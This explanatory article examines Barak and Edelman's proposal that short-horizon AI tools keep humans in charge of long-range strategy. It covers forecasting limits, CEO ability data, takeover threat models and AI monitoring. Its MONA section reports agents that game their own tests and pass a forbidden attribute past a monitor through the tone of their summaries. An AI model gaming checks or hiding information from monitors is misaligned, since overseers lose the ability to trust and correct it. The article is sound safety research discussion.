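# Keeping humans in charge of long-range decisions with short-horizon AI tools

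## The proposal and the reasoning behind it

One proposal for keeping people in control of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) divides work according to how soon anyone can judge the result. AI would do work such as writing programs, designing bridges and forecasting next week's sales, while people would keep the decisions that can only be judged years later, such as a company's or country's strategy. The proposal responds to a question about what intelligence is good for: if AI surpasses people at most skills, must it also end up setting the direction?

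In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that superior skill need not put AI in charge. They expected AI to overtake the human performance of their day within the following few decades in software engineering, hacking, marketing, visual design and at least parts of scientific discovery. But they pointed out that companies and countries do not pick their most intelligent members as leaders now, and that a highly intelligent AI might likewise be most useful in the laboratory or the engineering department.

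### The systems in question

Many current AI systems start from a language model, a program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Training means adjusting the program's numerical settings, often billions of them, to improve its performance on a chosen measure, called the training objective. An agent is a system that takes actions as well as producing text. Developers can turn a language model into an agent by connecting it to tools such as a web browser or a command line. The tools run the model's output as commands, and each result goes back into the model as input for the next step.

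Developers often use reinforcement learning to make a system better at a job. The system attempts the job many times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number (the reward), and training adjusts the system's settings to make high-scoring behavior more likely. In chess, the reward can come at the end, for winning. A system can therefore learn to make a move that looks bad at the time, such as giving up its queen, because similar moves tend to lead to a win. Barak and Edelman trace part of the worry about AI to this feature, because a future system might pursue distant results in the same way among people and institutions, and people might not want those results.

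### Work judged soon and work judged late

Barak and Edelman sort work by when people can assess it. A software developer, an architect or an artist delivers a product that people can judge on its own merits. Designing a bridge counts as short-term work even though the bridge has to last for decades, because engineers have standard measures of load and stability and can test a design before anyone builds it. The leader of a company or country, however, has to choose a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until it has been carried out. The same distinction applies to goals. Picking stocks today to maximize next week's return is a short-term goal, while raising a company's market value over a decade, or a country's output over a generation, is a long-term one.

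A long-term goal, as Barak and Edelman use the term, involves great complexity and many other actors as well as a long span of time. The standard they use is the planning that a takeover of the world would require, including founding companies to raise money, winning political campaigns in several countries, and building laboratories without detection. Short-horizon AI, which they call "short-term AI", has only goals whose results people can judge soon. Long-horizon AI forms and pursues its own plans over years, with many other actors involved.

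Barak and Edelman say a system has the goal X if the simplest explanation of its past actions is that it was trying to achieve X, subject to other constraints or objectives. This definition doesn't depend on whether the system is conscious or has an inner life. It makes long-term goals hard to spot early, because an observer may need a long record of behavior before one explanation is clearly the simplest.

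The contrast between occupations is also only a rough one. A commenter on the essay objected that science depends on long programs of work. For example, Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional spaces, but its usefulness was far from obvious until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. The commenter added that many companies care mostly about the next quarter and many politicians about the next election. This seems right, and it means that most jobs include both long-horizon and short-horizon decisions. An engineer makes some long-horizon decisions, and a chief executive makes plenty whose results will be clear within a few months.

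### The two firms

Barak and Edelman's argument centers on a thought experiment about two competing firms. A person runs one of them with AI engineers and AI advisers, while the other consists entirely of AI. The comparison is meant to replace a more familiar one, in which unaided people compete against a machine, as in chess, and lose. Outside chess, people can use every tool they have, including AI. On this view, the relevant contest is therefore between people with short-horizon AI and a long-horizon AI with the same tools. Parity means that the people do about as well.

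In a footnote, Barak and Edelman record a warning about parity from chess. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a person and a chess program regularly beat programs playing alone. Chess programs became much stronger after AlphaZero, which learned the game by reinforcement learning, and nobody seems to have held a major tournament for such teams since, presumably because the human no longer added anything. Barak and Edelman's case for parity in business and politics therefore has to rest on some difference between those fields and chess. They argue that a cleverer planner gains little in those fields because chance and the reactions of many people soon make any forecast unreliable.

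They also describe two roles that AI could play at the top of a firm. One is an adviser, which simulates the effects of possible decisions and may recommend one, while a person decides. For this to work, the adviser must be able to explain how its recommendation would improve a measure people understand. For example, it might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share. A manager can dispute that reasoning and later check whether market share rose.

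An AI chief executive chooses the firm's strategy and carries it out. Its plan may not make measurable progress at every step, no short explanation shows why the plan is good, and only those who keep following it benefit. Barak and Edelman compare it to a queen sacrifice in chess that can be justified only by an enormous tree of moves and countermoves. The firm's owners would have to trust the system blindly.

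In 2022 they saw strong evidence that AI would help with lower-level decisions once somebody had set the strategy. They saw less evidence that it would help as an adviser on strategy, though they thought this plausible, and little to no evidence for an AI chief executive. They could not rule out an AI with a superhuman "gut feeling" for business that it could not explain, but nothing in machine learning's successes up to then suggested one.

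A firm could shift from one role to the other without deciding to. A manager who accepts every recommendation because the earlier ones turned out well has delegated the decision, even if the manager is still formally responsible for it.

### What loss of control would require

Loss of control, in Barak and Edelman's usage, is a scenario in which AI systems act in the world in pursuit of long-term goals at odds with human interests, and become so powerful that they could destroy much or all of humanity. A "powerful" AI is a single system that far outperforms all of today's people across many fields. They assume that such systems will exist. For loss of control to follow, they argue, two hypotheses must both be true:

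1. There will be a powerful AI that has long-term goals.
2. In several key domains, only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful.

Barak and Edelman argue that the danger from a hostile system far more capable than any person depends on Hypothesis 2 as well as Hypothesis 1. They expect people to have powerful short-horizon AI by the time anyone builds such a system, so it would have to be stronger than people equipped with that AI, not just people as they are today. It would have that advantage only if short-horizon AI were much weaker than long-horizon AI in the fields that decide the contest, which is Hypothesis 2. In that case, a country or company that used only short-horizon AI would also put itself at a severe disadvantage. If Hypothesis 2 is false, people with short-horizon AI can in principle compete with the hostile system.

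Equally strong tools help only if the people who need them have them in time and use enough of them for defense. Humans might also lose control through the combined behavior of many systems trained only on short tasks, a possibility the two hypotheses leave out.

Barak and Edelman put forward six claims that, in their view, cast significant doubt on Hypothesis 2:

1. The returns to skill in processing information diminish as the horizon grows longer.
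2. It may be possible to extract powerful short-term modules from long-term systems.
3. There may be "scaling laws" that fix how much performance an AI system can achieve with a given amount of data and computing power.
4. In reinforcement learning, the useful training signal may shrink exponentially as the horizon lengthens.
5. There will be powerful AI systems whose training objective depends only on a fairly short span of actions or outputs.
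6. A long-term goal will necessarily emerge from training on a short-term objective only if the goal correlates with that objective or has some causal relation to it.

Claim 1 is the reason to expect parity. Claims 2 to 6 are about how developers build AI and whether strong systems without long-term goals are a realistic product.

### The safety strategy

If the six claims hold, developers should put more effort into systems that are as powerful as long-horizon AI but have only short-term goals, and people should use these systems as tools while keeping the long-range decisions for themselves. Barak and Edelman contrast this with the main line of safety research at the time. Societies restrain bad actors by prevention (locks), by deterrence (penalties) and by teaching children good values. Research on loss of control had concentrated on alignment, the effort to make an AI's goals match human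 ones, which is the counterpart of teaching values. Researchers expected AI to become too powerful for locks or penalties to work. If short-horizon systems can be as powerful as long-horizon ones, prevention becomes worth the effort again.

Much of the prevention would be computer security. Short-horizon AI could help programmers produce far more software that is mathematically proven to meet its specification (formal verification), which would remove weaknesses that a hostile AI would exploit. It could also monitor other AI systems, harden networks against intrusion and detect misinformation. Barak and Edelman stress that this work is useful even if no AI ever turns against people, because the same defenses stop human attackers.

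The strategy limits AI to short-horizon goals but does not restrict it to giving advice. Barak and Edelman's short-horizon AI "absolutely includes" systems that drive cars and execute trades, because the results of a journey or a trade arrive soon. An advice-only rule would ban both. It would also allow a system that only gives advice but shapes that advice over many years to bring about some distant outcome, which a limit on goals is meant to exclude. Short-horizon systems that are allowed to act can do damage directly. A trading program, for example, can lose a great deal of money in an afternoon. Barak and Edelman concede that short-horizon systems carry many risks of their own.

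### Three meanings of "horizon"

People arguing about the strategy often confuse three quantities. For example, a coding agent might work for two days on a job that would take a skilled programmer a month, with automatic tests to score the finished program.

An AI's task horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. If the agent succeeds at half of all jobs that take a skilled human a month, its task horizon at 50 percent success is one month, even though it needs only two days. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calls this quantity the "time horizon".

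Training horizon is the span of actions and results over which training rewards a system. If the developers ran the agent through whole jobs and rewarded only the final test score, its training horizon would be the full two days. If they scored each edit for its immediate effect, the training horizon would be minutes, but the agent might still manage the two-day job. Next-token prediction is the extreme case. Its objective covers one token at a time, yet the model can write long documents.

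A system's goal horizon is how far in the future the outcomes it pursues are. If everything a coding agent does makes sense as an attempt to pass its tests, its goal horizon ends with the job. But if it deliberately wrote the program so that the company would still depend on it a year later, its goal horizon is a year or more, even though the job and the test score could be exactly the same.

The safety strategy is to limit a system's goal horizon, or how far ahead its goals reach, so evidence that agents can finish increasingly long tasks does not refute it. Training on short tasks does not by itself guarantee a short goal horizon. Claims 5 and 6 are meant to connect the two, on the grounds that such training gives a system little reason to develop distant goals.

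### The authors' later views

Neither author appears to have published a revision of the essay. It fitted Barak's views more closely than Edelman's, as they both noted when they published it. Edelman now leads work on agent security at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, according to NIST's *Benjamin Edelman* (2024). Barak, a Harvard professor who also works on alignment at OpenAI, has written a good deal about AI safety since then, and the basis of his argument has changed.

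Barak's view changed little at first. In *GPT as an intelligence forklift* (2023), he described a language model as something that lends intelligence to an agent, human or artificial, without being an agent itself. By *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), his argument no longer involved short horizons. He now wanted AI systems to comply with detailed specifications, and people to write the rules, change them and decide when to break them. He also argued that humanity could survive a hostile superintelligence as long as AI systems on the side of defense outweighed it. This kept the 2022 idea that relative power decides the outcome, but the defenders no longer had to be short-horizon AI.

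The same goes for monitoring. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), Barak reported continued exponential growth in capabilities and no very significant scheming or collusion among models, and concluded that developers can use models to watch other models. A model now qualifies as a monitor because it does the task in its instructions. In comments from 2026, Barak said this would be undermined by behavior that only makes sense if models have persistent long-term goals of their own that are the same whether they are acting or monitoring.

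Barak has become more emphatic about long-term planning. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) discusses the OpenAI model that refuted the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry. A summary of the model's reasoning ran to 125 pages, and Barak took this as clear proof that it "can conceive and execute long-term plans". By the standards of the 2022 essay, though, a mathematical proof is a short-horizon product, because others can check it on its own merits as soon as it exists and no rivals react while it is being produced. The result is strong evidence of a long task horizon but much weaker evidence about strategy among many competing actors, which was the subject of the 2022 essay.

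The largest change is in the reason for keeping people in charge. In 2022 the reason was that an AI chief executive would have at most a small advantage over a human one. In *All Watched Over* (2026), Barak expects AI to become far more intelligent than people and concedes that the temptation to give it more control, for economic or military advantage, may be hard to resist, but he says people can choose not to. In his comments he adds that handing control to AI might make sense if the aim were to maximize energy production as fast as possible, but nobody has to adopt that aim. This argument supports human leadership even if it proves to be a disadvantage, and it relies more on restraint than the 2022 essay did.

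### What has to hold

The strategy therefore depends on three conditions. First, developers must be able to limit powerful AI to short-term goals. Barak and Edelman wrote that short-term systems "cannot by design" have long-term goals, but allowed in a footnote that training in short episodes could produce them by accident. Second, human leaders using short-term AI must perform at least roughly as well as AI leaders, or human leadership becomes a growing disadvantage as AI improves. Third, competitors must not abandon the arrangement, whether because an AI chief executive would do better or because a rival believes it would.

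The conditions can partly compensate for one another. If parity is exact, firms and governments need little agreement, because nobody gains by defecting. They might still agree to accept a small disadvantage if parity narrowly fails. But restraint cannot make up for a failure to keep AI to short-term goals, because the systems people rely on for defense would then be part of the danger.

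## Does intelligence pay less over longer horizons?

Barak and Edelman argue for parity on the grounds that a strategist has to estimate what each option would lead to, and that such estimates become unreliable over longer horizons, no matter who makes them.

### The curve

They illustrate the claim with a curve, which they label a cartoon, that plots prediction error against how far ahead someone is predicting. For near events, a sophisticated method beats a simple one by a wide margin. Its error then grows with distance until it matches that of a simple rule, such as a long-run average, and the curve flattens.

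Barak and Edelman's main example is weather. A computer model of the atmosphere predicts tomorrow's temperature far better than the historical average for the date does. For a day three months away, the average is nearly as good as any other method, and a larger computer adds almost nothing. They think forecasts of whole economies behave much the same way. They also cite advice from Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, that people should spend their effort on questions of medium difficulty, because rules of thumb can handle the easy ones and nothing helps much with the hardest.

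The skill needed to make the best possible forecast follows a different curve in their drawing, rising at first and then falling, because past a certain distance the best possible forecast is the simple rule, which anyone can apply. They conclude that AI will have a "sweet spot" at horizons that are not too long, and that a company's strategy usually lies well beyond it.

### How much foresight better information buys

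Barak and Edelman call large human systems "chaotic" because small differences at the start lead to large differences later. They don't claim that these systems meet the formal definition of chaos. In a system that does, such differences grow exponentially, which makes it possible to calculate how much a better forecaster gains.

Suppose a forecaster's picture of the present is wrong by δ₀, errors grow at a rate λ, and the forecast stops being useful once the error reaches a tolerated size Δ. After a time t the error is δ₀e^(λt), so the predictable span is

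T = ln(Δ / δ₀) / λ

Returns diminish because the forecast horizon grows only with the logarithm of measurement accuracy. If errors double every two days, λ is about 0.35 per day, and measuring the present a thousand times more accurately adds ln(1000) / 0.35, or about 20 days. Another thousandfold improvement adds only another 20 days.

The result depends heavily on how fast errors grow, and Barak and Edelman give no doubling time for markets or politics. Measuring a system a thousand times more accurately always extends a forecast by about ten doubling times, because ten doublings multiply an error by roughly a thousand. If errors about an industry doubled once a year, that would add ten years, which is longer than most corporate plans. But it's hard to see how anyone could measure an industry that much more accurately, since much of what matters is in the heads of customers and competitors.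 The formula also assumes that the forecaster knows how the system works. In business, forecasters often have a wrong model as well as poor data, and greater intelligence might help most with the model.

### Growth without an equilibrium

In the online discussion of Barak and Edelman's essay, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected that they had misapplied chaos theory. The theory's central result concerns systems that stay within a bounded range of states, as the weather does. In many such systems, information about the starting point eventually stops being useful, and every forecast converges on the same long-run distribution. But wealth and technology have no upper limit that matters at present. Both have grown for a long time without reaching equilibrium, and Kosoy thought this left ample room for an AI to plan better than people.

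Barak replied that a fairly simple rule best captures the predictable part of the future, which includes the growth, and that the rest is chaotic and amounts to noise in the long run. He added that complex rules are generally more sensitive to noise, and referred to theorems about Boolean functions, which turn a list of yes-or-no facts into a yes-or-no answer.

For example, suppose there are 21 facts, each equally likely to be true or false, and the record of each has a one in 20 chance of being wrong. A rule that answers "yes" when most of the facts are true will still be correct about 88 percent of the time. A rule that answers "yes" when an odd number are true will be correct only about 55 percent of the time, because a single wrong record reverses the answer. An elaborate plan in which every step has to go right is more like the second rule.

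Kosoy was not convinced and said the argument needed to be more rigorous. In her view, many processes run at different speeds at once, and the state each one settles into influences the slower ones. A planner can therefore start with the slow processes and work backwards through the faster ones to decide what to do now.

Barak's reply is stronger for totals than for shares. A trend line may predict the world's output in 2040 about as well as anything can, but it doesn't predict who will own that output, which is what rival firms and countries compete over. In a growing economy, a firm that gets ahead can also reinvest its profits and get further ahead, so the effect of a clever move can last instead of fading as it would in a system that returns to equilibrium. Better planning could therefore bring benefits over many years even if nobody can forecast those years in detail.

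### Where extra intelligence helps most

Another commenter agreed that foresight decays with distance but thought Barak and Edelman had drawn the skill curve wrongly. The commenter argued that even very chaotic systems usually have some hidden structure, and that it takes intelligence to find a good rule of thumb and know when to use it. The skill needed for the best possible forecast would therefore keep rising with distance, while the benefit of being smarter than someone else would peak at middle distances.

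The chaotic system above behaves this way. Suppose one forecaster's predictions fail after 10 days, and a rival who measures a thousand times more accurately can predict 30 days ahead. Both do well at day 5 and fail at day 40, so the rival's advantage is almost entirely between days 10 and 30.

Barak and Edelman could accept this correction, since it still gives AI a sweet spot. The harder question is where human leaders are on the curve. Another commenter noted that the essay's claim requires people to be close to the best possible performance at long-range strategy already, which the existence of a limit doesn't establish. Human plans might typically fail after two years when a better planner could see six years ahead. Barak denied that people are superior to AI in any way and made a narrower claim, that an AI chief executive would not dominate a human one as a chess program dominates a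 human player. We need measurements to know how far ahead the gap extends, and the forecasting experiments and simulated companies in later sections provide some.

### Short plans and revised plans

A rival that is stronger over short horizons might not need long plans. One commenter imagined a superintelligence with no advantage in long-range planning. It would choose simple plans that used its other advantages, breaking into computer networks, installing copies of itself there, and finding skilled people willing to build what it needed. Another commenter said that being one step ahead is often enough to defeat an adversary.

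Barak answered a similar point from Kosoy about hacking. He expected attackers and defenders to keep searching for unknown flaws as they do now, with AI helping both and not necessarily favoring either. If so, the outcome depends on whether the two sides have equally good tools, and foresight matters less.

But people may get less out of the same tools, because they have to tell a short-horizon system what to do. Kosoy argued that even a goal such as preventing a break-in is difficult to specify. A proof that a program is secure, for example, doesn't help if the attacker exploits a hardware fault that the proof left out. Barak pointed out that security specialists already catalogue and score vulnerabilities, and that anyone can check whether an attack works. This is a better answer for attackers than for defenders, because no test can prove that a defender has closed every way in.

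Long-range strategy also requires less foresight than long-range prediction, because a strategist can change the plan as events unfold. In the chaotic system above, taking new measurements every two days keeps the error from growing to more than twice its original size. Similarly, a retailer can open ten trial shops, look at the sales after six months, and expand the formats that did well. After ten years it may have a business that nobody could have predicted, without ever having relied on a forecast longer than six months.

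This reduces the value of seeing far ahead, which favors parity. It also means that a series of good short-term decisions can amount to a good long-term strategy, and Barak and Edelman themselves expect AI to be strongest at short-term decisions. A human leader with short-horizon AI can also revise plans, so parity depends on how quickly the leader can take in new advice and act on it, and on how often the leader makes that advice worse. Foresight still matters for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as a merger or a war.

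### The test scores of Swedish leaders

For evidence about people, Barak and Edelman used scores from a cognitive ability test that the Swedish army gave young men at enlistment. They took the average scores for several occupations from a study by Dal Bó and colleagues. The test has a nine-point scale with a mean of about 5 and a standard deviation of about 2.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
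|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |

The leaders scored lower than the doctors and economists, though most of the leaders earned more. Barak and Edelman argue that AI's main advantage over people would be in processing large amounts of information quickly, an ability that test scores roughly measure in humans. If that ability were the key to leadership, they would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1 percent, about three standard deviations above the mean. This test could not have shown such a result, because its scale stops at 9, two standard deviations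 above the mean.

Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2015) matched the enlistment scores of more than a million Swedish men with records of who later ran a company. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17 percent for cognitive ability. In a later version of the study, Adams and colleagues combined cognitive ability, noncognitive ability and height into one measure, which put the median large-company chief executive in the top 5 percent. Chief executives differed most from other highly skilled professionals in noncognitive ability. Chief executives' pay rose almost linearly with the three traits, but the correlations were fairly low. The researchers concluded that the traits seemed necessary but not sufficient for reaching the top.

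Studies of pay have produced conflicting results on how ability relates to earnings among the highest earners. Marc Keuschnigg, a sociologist at Linköping University, led a study of 59,387 Swedish men (reported in Fortune, 2023). Ability rose with wages up to about 600,000 kronor a year and then leveled off, and the top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than the group just below them. *Notes on the shape of the ability earnings relation*, which uses data on Finnish conscripts, reports instead that the relationship becomes steeper near the top. Neither result is specifically about people who make long-range decisions.

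Critics in the discussion thought the chief executives' scores showed very little, mainly because companies select leaders for many qualities at once. Suppose a dozen unrelated qualities matter equally, and companies choose people who are three standard deviations above average on the total. They will average only 3/√12, or about 0.87, standard deviations above the mean on each quality. This is close to the actual figure for large Swedish companies, yet in the example intelligence matters as much as any other quality. Experience matters too, and boards may not choose the best candidates. Barak and Edelman doubt that boards make this mistake on a large scale, because chief executives' high pay gives companies a strong reason to hire smarter ones if it would help.

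The data also cover only the human range. Barak said he could not rule out a sudden change at a level equivalent to an IQ of 1,000, but he saw no evidence for one. Edelman conceded that the comparison of chief executives might be the weakest point in the essay, and said that good evidence seemed very difficult to find. He added that even if smarter chief executives would do better, advanced short-horizon AI might give existing ones the same improvement. Parity depends more on this last point than on the Swedish scores, because it can hold even if intelligence is useful at the top of a company, as long as people can get enough of it from their tools.

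### Winning agreement

A chief executive also has to persuade other people to carry out the strategy. Barak and Edelman doubted that superior intelligence helps much with persuasion, and gave the example of trying to talk a dog into giving up a bone. One commenter answered that a person is much better at this than another dog, because a person can distract the dog or offer it something it wants more.

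In *AI as Strategist*, the economist Joshua Gans (2025) models this part of the job mathematically. He uses Eric van den Steen's definition of strategy as the smallest set of choices that best guides an organization's other choices. In the model, a company faces several decisions, each with its own manager. Each decision has a best answer when considered alone, but the decisions also have to fit together. A luxury brand, for example, may need high-quality production in small batches.

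A strategist with formal control over a decision simply makes it. Without control, the strategist can only recommend, and the manager follows the recommendation with probability ρ, which Gans calls the agreement parameter. If the strategist is right with probability s and the manager with probability m, the chance of a right decision after a recommendation is

ρs + (1 − ρ)m

In one of Gans's examples, an AI strategist is right about a product's technical design 85 percent of the time and a human strategist 70 percent. If the strategist has formal control, the AI is 15 points better. If the strategist can only recommend, managers follow the AI 60 percent of the time and the human 90 percent, so the result also depends on the managers' own judgment. When managers are right 30 percent of the time on their own, the final decision is right 66 percent of the time with the human strategist and 63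 percent with the AI. When they are right more than 40 percent of the time, the AI is ahead again, because managers who ignore it make fewer mistakes. In this example, then, greater agreement outweighs better judgment only when the managers are quite poor at the decision.

A strategist can also add value by making decisions fit together, even without knowing more than the managers about any of them. In another of Gans's examples, a retail chain's strategist knows less about store formats than the manager in charge of them, but sees that the format has to suit the chain's chosen market.

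Gans assumes that managers will trust AI more where there is plenty of data and less where a decision depends on judgment. In his examples, managers follow the AI 85 percent of the time and the human 70 percent for a supply chain, but 40 percent and 80 percent for entry into a new market. He calls this picture of AI a caricature and the paper a thought experiment, so these numbers are assumptions, not findings. He concludes from them that AI needs formal authority least where its analysis is best, because managers follow its advice anyway, a result he considers counterintuitive.

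Human leaders may thus have an advantage unrelated to foresight. Barak made a similar point in the discussion when he said that an AI would have to be "twice as good" to overcome people's distrust. Kosoy replied that an AI could pose as a human or work through one, and that plenty of people would volunteer to help it for money and status. Gans expects managers to agree with an AI more often as it builds a record of success, and notes that it could explain its strategy to every manager at once, which no human chief executive has time to do.

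### An advantage that nobody can prove yet

If a long-horizon AI did have an advantage, it might take a long time to become clear. In a made-up example, an AI-led firm and a human-led firm start at the same size. The AI-led firm grows 10 percentage points a year faster on average, but luck makes the yearly gap vary with a standard deviation of 20 points. With continuous compounding, the AI-led firm will typically be twice as large as the human-led firm after ln(2) / 0.10, or about 7 years.

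An observer can check whether this is more than luck by averaging the yearly gaps. After n years, the standard error of that average is 20/√n points. A common test is whether the average is at least two standard errors above zero. A 10-point edge can be expected to reach that level after 16 years, when 2 × 20/√n = 10. By then the AI-led firm will typically be about five times as large as its rival.

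Smaller advantages are much harder to detect. With an edge of 2 points a year, the AI-led firm doubles its relative size in about 35 years, but the edge takes 400 years to reach two standard errors. Halving an edge doubles the time the firm needs to double its relative size and quadruples the time needed to detect the edge. With this much noise, only an edge greater than about 23 points a year reaches two standard errors before the firm's relative size doubles.

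Luck can also look like an advantage. Even if the AI-led firm had no edge, it would have about a 13 percent chance of growing 10 percentage points a year faster than its rival over five years. Some boards might therefore hand their strategy to an AI because of a lucky streak.

Comparing many firms would make an edge detectable sooner. With 100 pairs of similar firms, and luck independent across pairs, a 2-point edge would reach two standard errors in 4 years instead of 400. But real firms share booms and recessions, and those that choose AI leadership may differ from the others in ways that also affect growth. There are too few countries for this approach to help much with them.

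A real advantage can therefore matter before anyone can prove it. A cautious board will be slower to delegate because it will have no firm evidence that an AI chief executive would do better. The same lack of evidence delays warnings, and by the time regulators or rivals can show that AI-led firms have an edge, those firms may already be several times larger than their competitors.

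## Can powerful AI be kept to short-term goals?

Human leaders can rely on short-horizon AI only if developers know how to build powerful systems that have no long-term goals of their own. Barak and Edelman suggested that developers could either extract the useful parts of a long-horizon system without its goals or train systems on short tasks from the start.

### Taking a long-horizon system apart

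Claim 2 is that developers may be able to extract modules that are as capable as the whole system but have only short-term goals. Barak and Edelman's example is AlphaZero, which inspired improvements to Stockfish, a chess program with many hand-coded features. But a chess program's goal already ends with the game, so the Stockfish programmers had no long-term goal to remove. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop methods for training AI on human feedback, replied in the essay's online discussion that it wasn't clear how anyone would extract such modules, even in principle. Edelman agreed that it would more likely than not be extremely hard.

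Barak and Edelman added that checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. Physicists needed thousands of years to arrive at quantum mechanics, but undergraduates can now learn it. A person might therefore be able to judge a system's proposals even if they couldn't have produced them. The training methods described below depend on people being able to do this.

Claim 3, about scaling laws, concerns how far a system could get ahead by improving its own software. A language model's prediction error L tends to fall with the computing power C that goes into training it, roughly as

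L = aC^(−b)

Edelman said that in the results he had seen, better designs lowered *a* but barely changed *b*, so anyone could match a better design by using a fixed multiple of the computing power. But that multiple can be large. If *b* is 0.05, matching a design that lowers *a* by 10 percent takes about eight times the computing power. Scaling laws may therefore slow a system that improves itself, but they don't keep its lead small or affect its goals.

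### Rewards that arrive late

Claim 4 is that long-delayed rewards are hard to learn from. Suppose an agent gets a reward only after 100 steps, and each step has a 5 percent chance of leading to a dead end. The chance of reaching the reward is 0.95^100, about 0.6 percent, or one attempt in 169. The other 168 attempts score zero, so their scores can't be used to separate good steps from bad ones. With 200 steps, only about one attempt in 28,500 succeeds.

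Barak and Edelman thought games were an exception because they allow few legal moves and a program can return to an earlier position and try something else; a company can't go back a year and try a different plan.

The difficulty of learning from long tasks depends heavily on the error rate. If each step has a 1 percent chance of leading to a dead end, 37 percent of 100-step attempts succeed, and if the chance is 0.1 percent, 90 percent do. Half of all attempts succeed when the number of steps is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so an agent that makes a tenth as many fatal mistakes per step can learn from tasks ten times as long.

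Developers usually start reinforcement learning with a language model that already performs most single steps well, so many attempts earn the reward from the beginning. Programming is also tractable for the same reasons games were, since automatic tests can score the result and a developer can reset the computer for another attempt. Developers were already training models on longer tasks by 2025, and task horizons have grown quickly. The barrier described in claim 4 is no longer a large one for software jobs lasting hours or days.

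Slow feedback is still a serious obstacle to learning strategy. A five-year plan produces one result in five years, and a company can't go back and try another. Barak argued in the online discussion that if longer horizons make training more expensive and good data scarcer, the most economical horizon may remain far shorter than a takeover would require. This cost-based version of the claim has held up better, although it assumes that agents can't learn strategy in simulations or carry over skills from shorter work.

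Developers can also try to reward progress on a distant question early. In *Recursive forecasting*, a proposal from the AI safety group Redwood Research, Arun suggests replacing one distant forecast with a chain of short-range forecasts that can each be checked soon after the model answers. The method works only if the developers keep control of the reward until the last step, so that the system can't interfere with later scores.

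### What short training objectives reward

According to claim 5, some powerful systems will have training objectives that cover only a short span of output, as next-token prediction does. One objection is that a system might pick up long-term goals later, while it works. Barak and Edelman answered that most of its abilities would come from training. By their estimate, a worker takes in about 2 million tokens a year, so a model trained on a trillion tokens has seen as much text as the worker would in 500,000 years. (The essay gives the figure as 5 million years, which appears to be an arithmetic slip.)

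Claim 6 concerns whether short objectives lead to long-term goals. A language model that wrote only the word "blah" would score badly on its first few tokens, because nothing makes them likely, but after ten or so repetitions the next "blah" would be easy to predict. A system that maximized its total score over a long text might accept low scores early on to get high scores later. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, didn't behave this way, because its training scored each token separately, on text written by people.

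Barak and Edelman gave a similar example about programming. An AI programmer that also writes the tests for its own future work could write a faulty test, accepting a low score now to get high scores later. They considered this worry unfounded if training rewards each task separately, because the system then gains nothing in training from sacrificing one task for the next.

### One-step training with a far-sighted overseer

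Researchers at Google DeepMind later built almost exactly this situation. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) presents a form of myopic training called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Myopic training rewards each step without regard to what it leads to, but this method adds a second score based on the step's expected consequences.

Its purpose is to prevent reward hacking that takes several steps, such as disabling a sensor now to collect undeserved rewards later. Developers normally deal with reward hacking by noticing it and changing the reward. This fails when the system's strategy is too subtle for them to notice.

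MONA works as follows:

1. The agent takes one action.
2. The environment gives a reward for the immediate result. In the middle of a task this is often zero.
3. An overseer, who may be a person or a model standing in for one, estimates how much the action will help later. The overseer doesn't wait to see what actually happens.
4. Training adds the two scores and makes the action more or less likely in the future. Nothing that happens later affects the score for this action.

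Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action at step i to maximize the expected value of

r(i) + γr(i+1) + γ²r(i+2) + … + γ^(T−i)r(T)

Here r(i) is the reward at step i, T is the last step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less. MONA replaces this with

r_I(i) + r_A(i)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval. Under the ordinary objective, an action that earns nothing now gets credit if it raises the reward five steps later. Under MONA it gets credit only if the overseer thinks it is a good idea. Farquhar and colleagues proved that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards when it acts. It still has an incentive to impress the overseer.

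They compared the two methods in three settings, giving both the same rewards.

**Writing tests.** The agent, a Gemini 1.5 Flash language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program. Another language model scored the tests for correctness, and the program's score depended on how many of the tests it passed. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to write tests that were correct but trivial. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent got lower scores in training but wrote better programs, as measured by separate tests it hadn't written. The result was the same in ten runs of each method.

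This supports the argument behind claim 6 but also shows its limit. When training counted both steps together, the agent sacrificed the quality of the tests to make the second step easier, as Barak and Edelman had imagined. It stopped doing so when training counted the steps separately.

**Judging loan applications.** The agent summarized an application and then used only the summary to accept or reject it. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70 percent of the time. A correct decision earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

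The ordinary agent scored higher than that while almost never triggering the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. One applicant, for example, earned $355 a year more than she spent. When the application listed her as Welsh, the summary mentioned a "very low debt-to-income ratio", and when it listed her as English, "very little disposable income". Changing an applicant's nationality changed the ordinary agent's decisions but not those of the MONA agent, which scored about 0.4.

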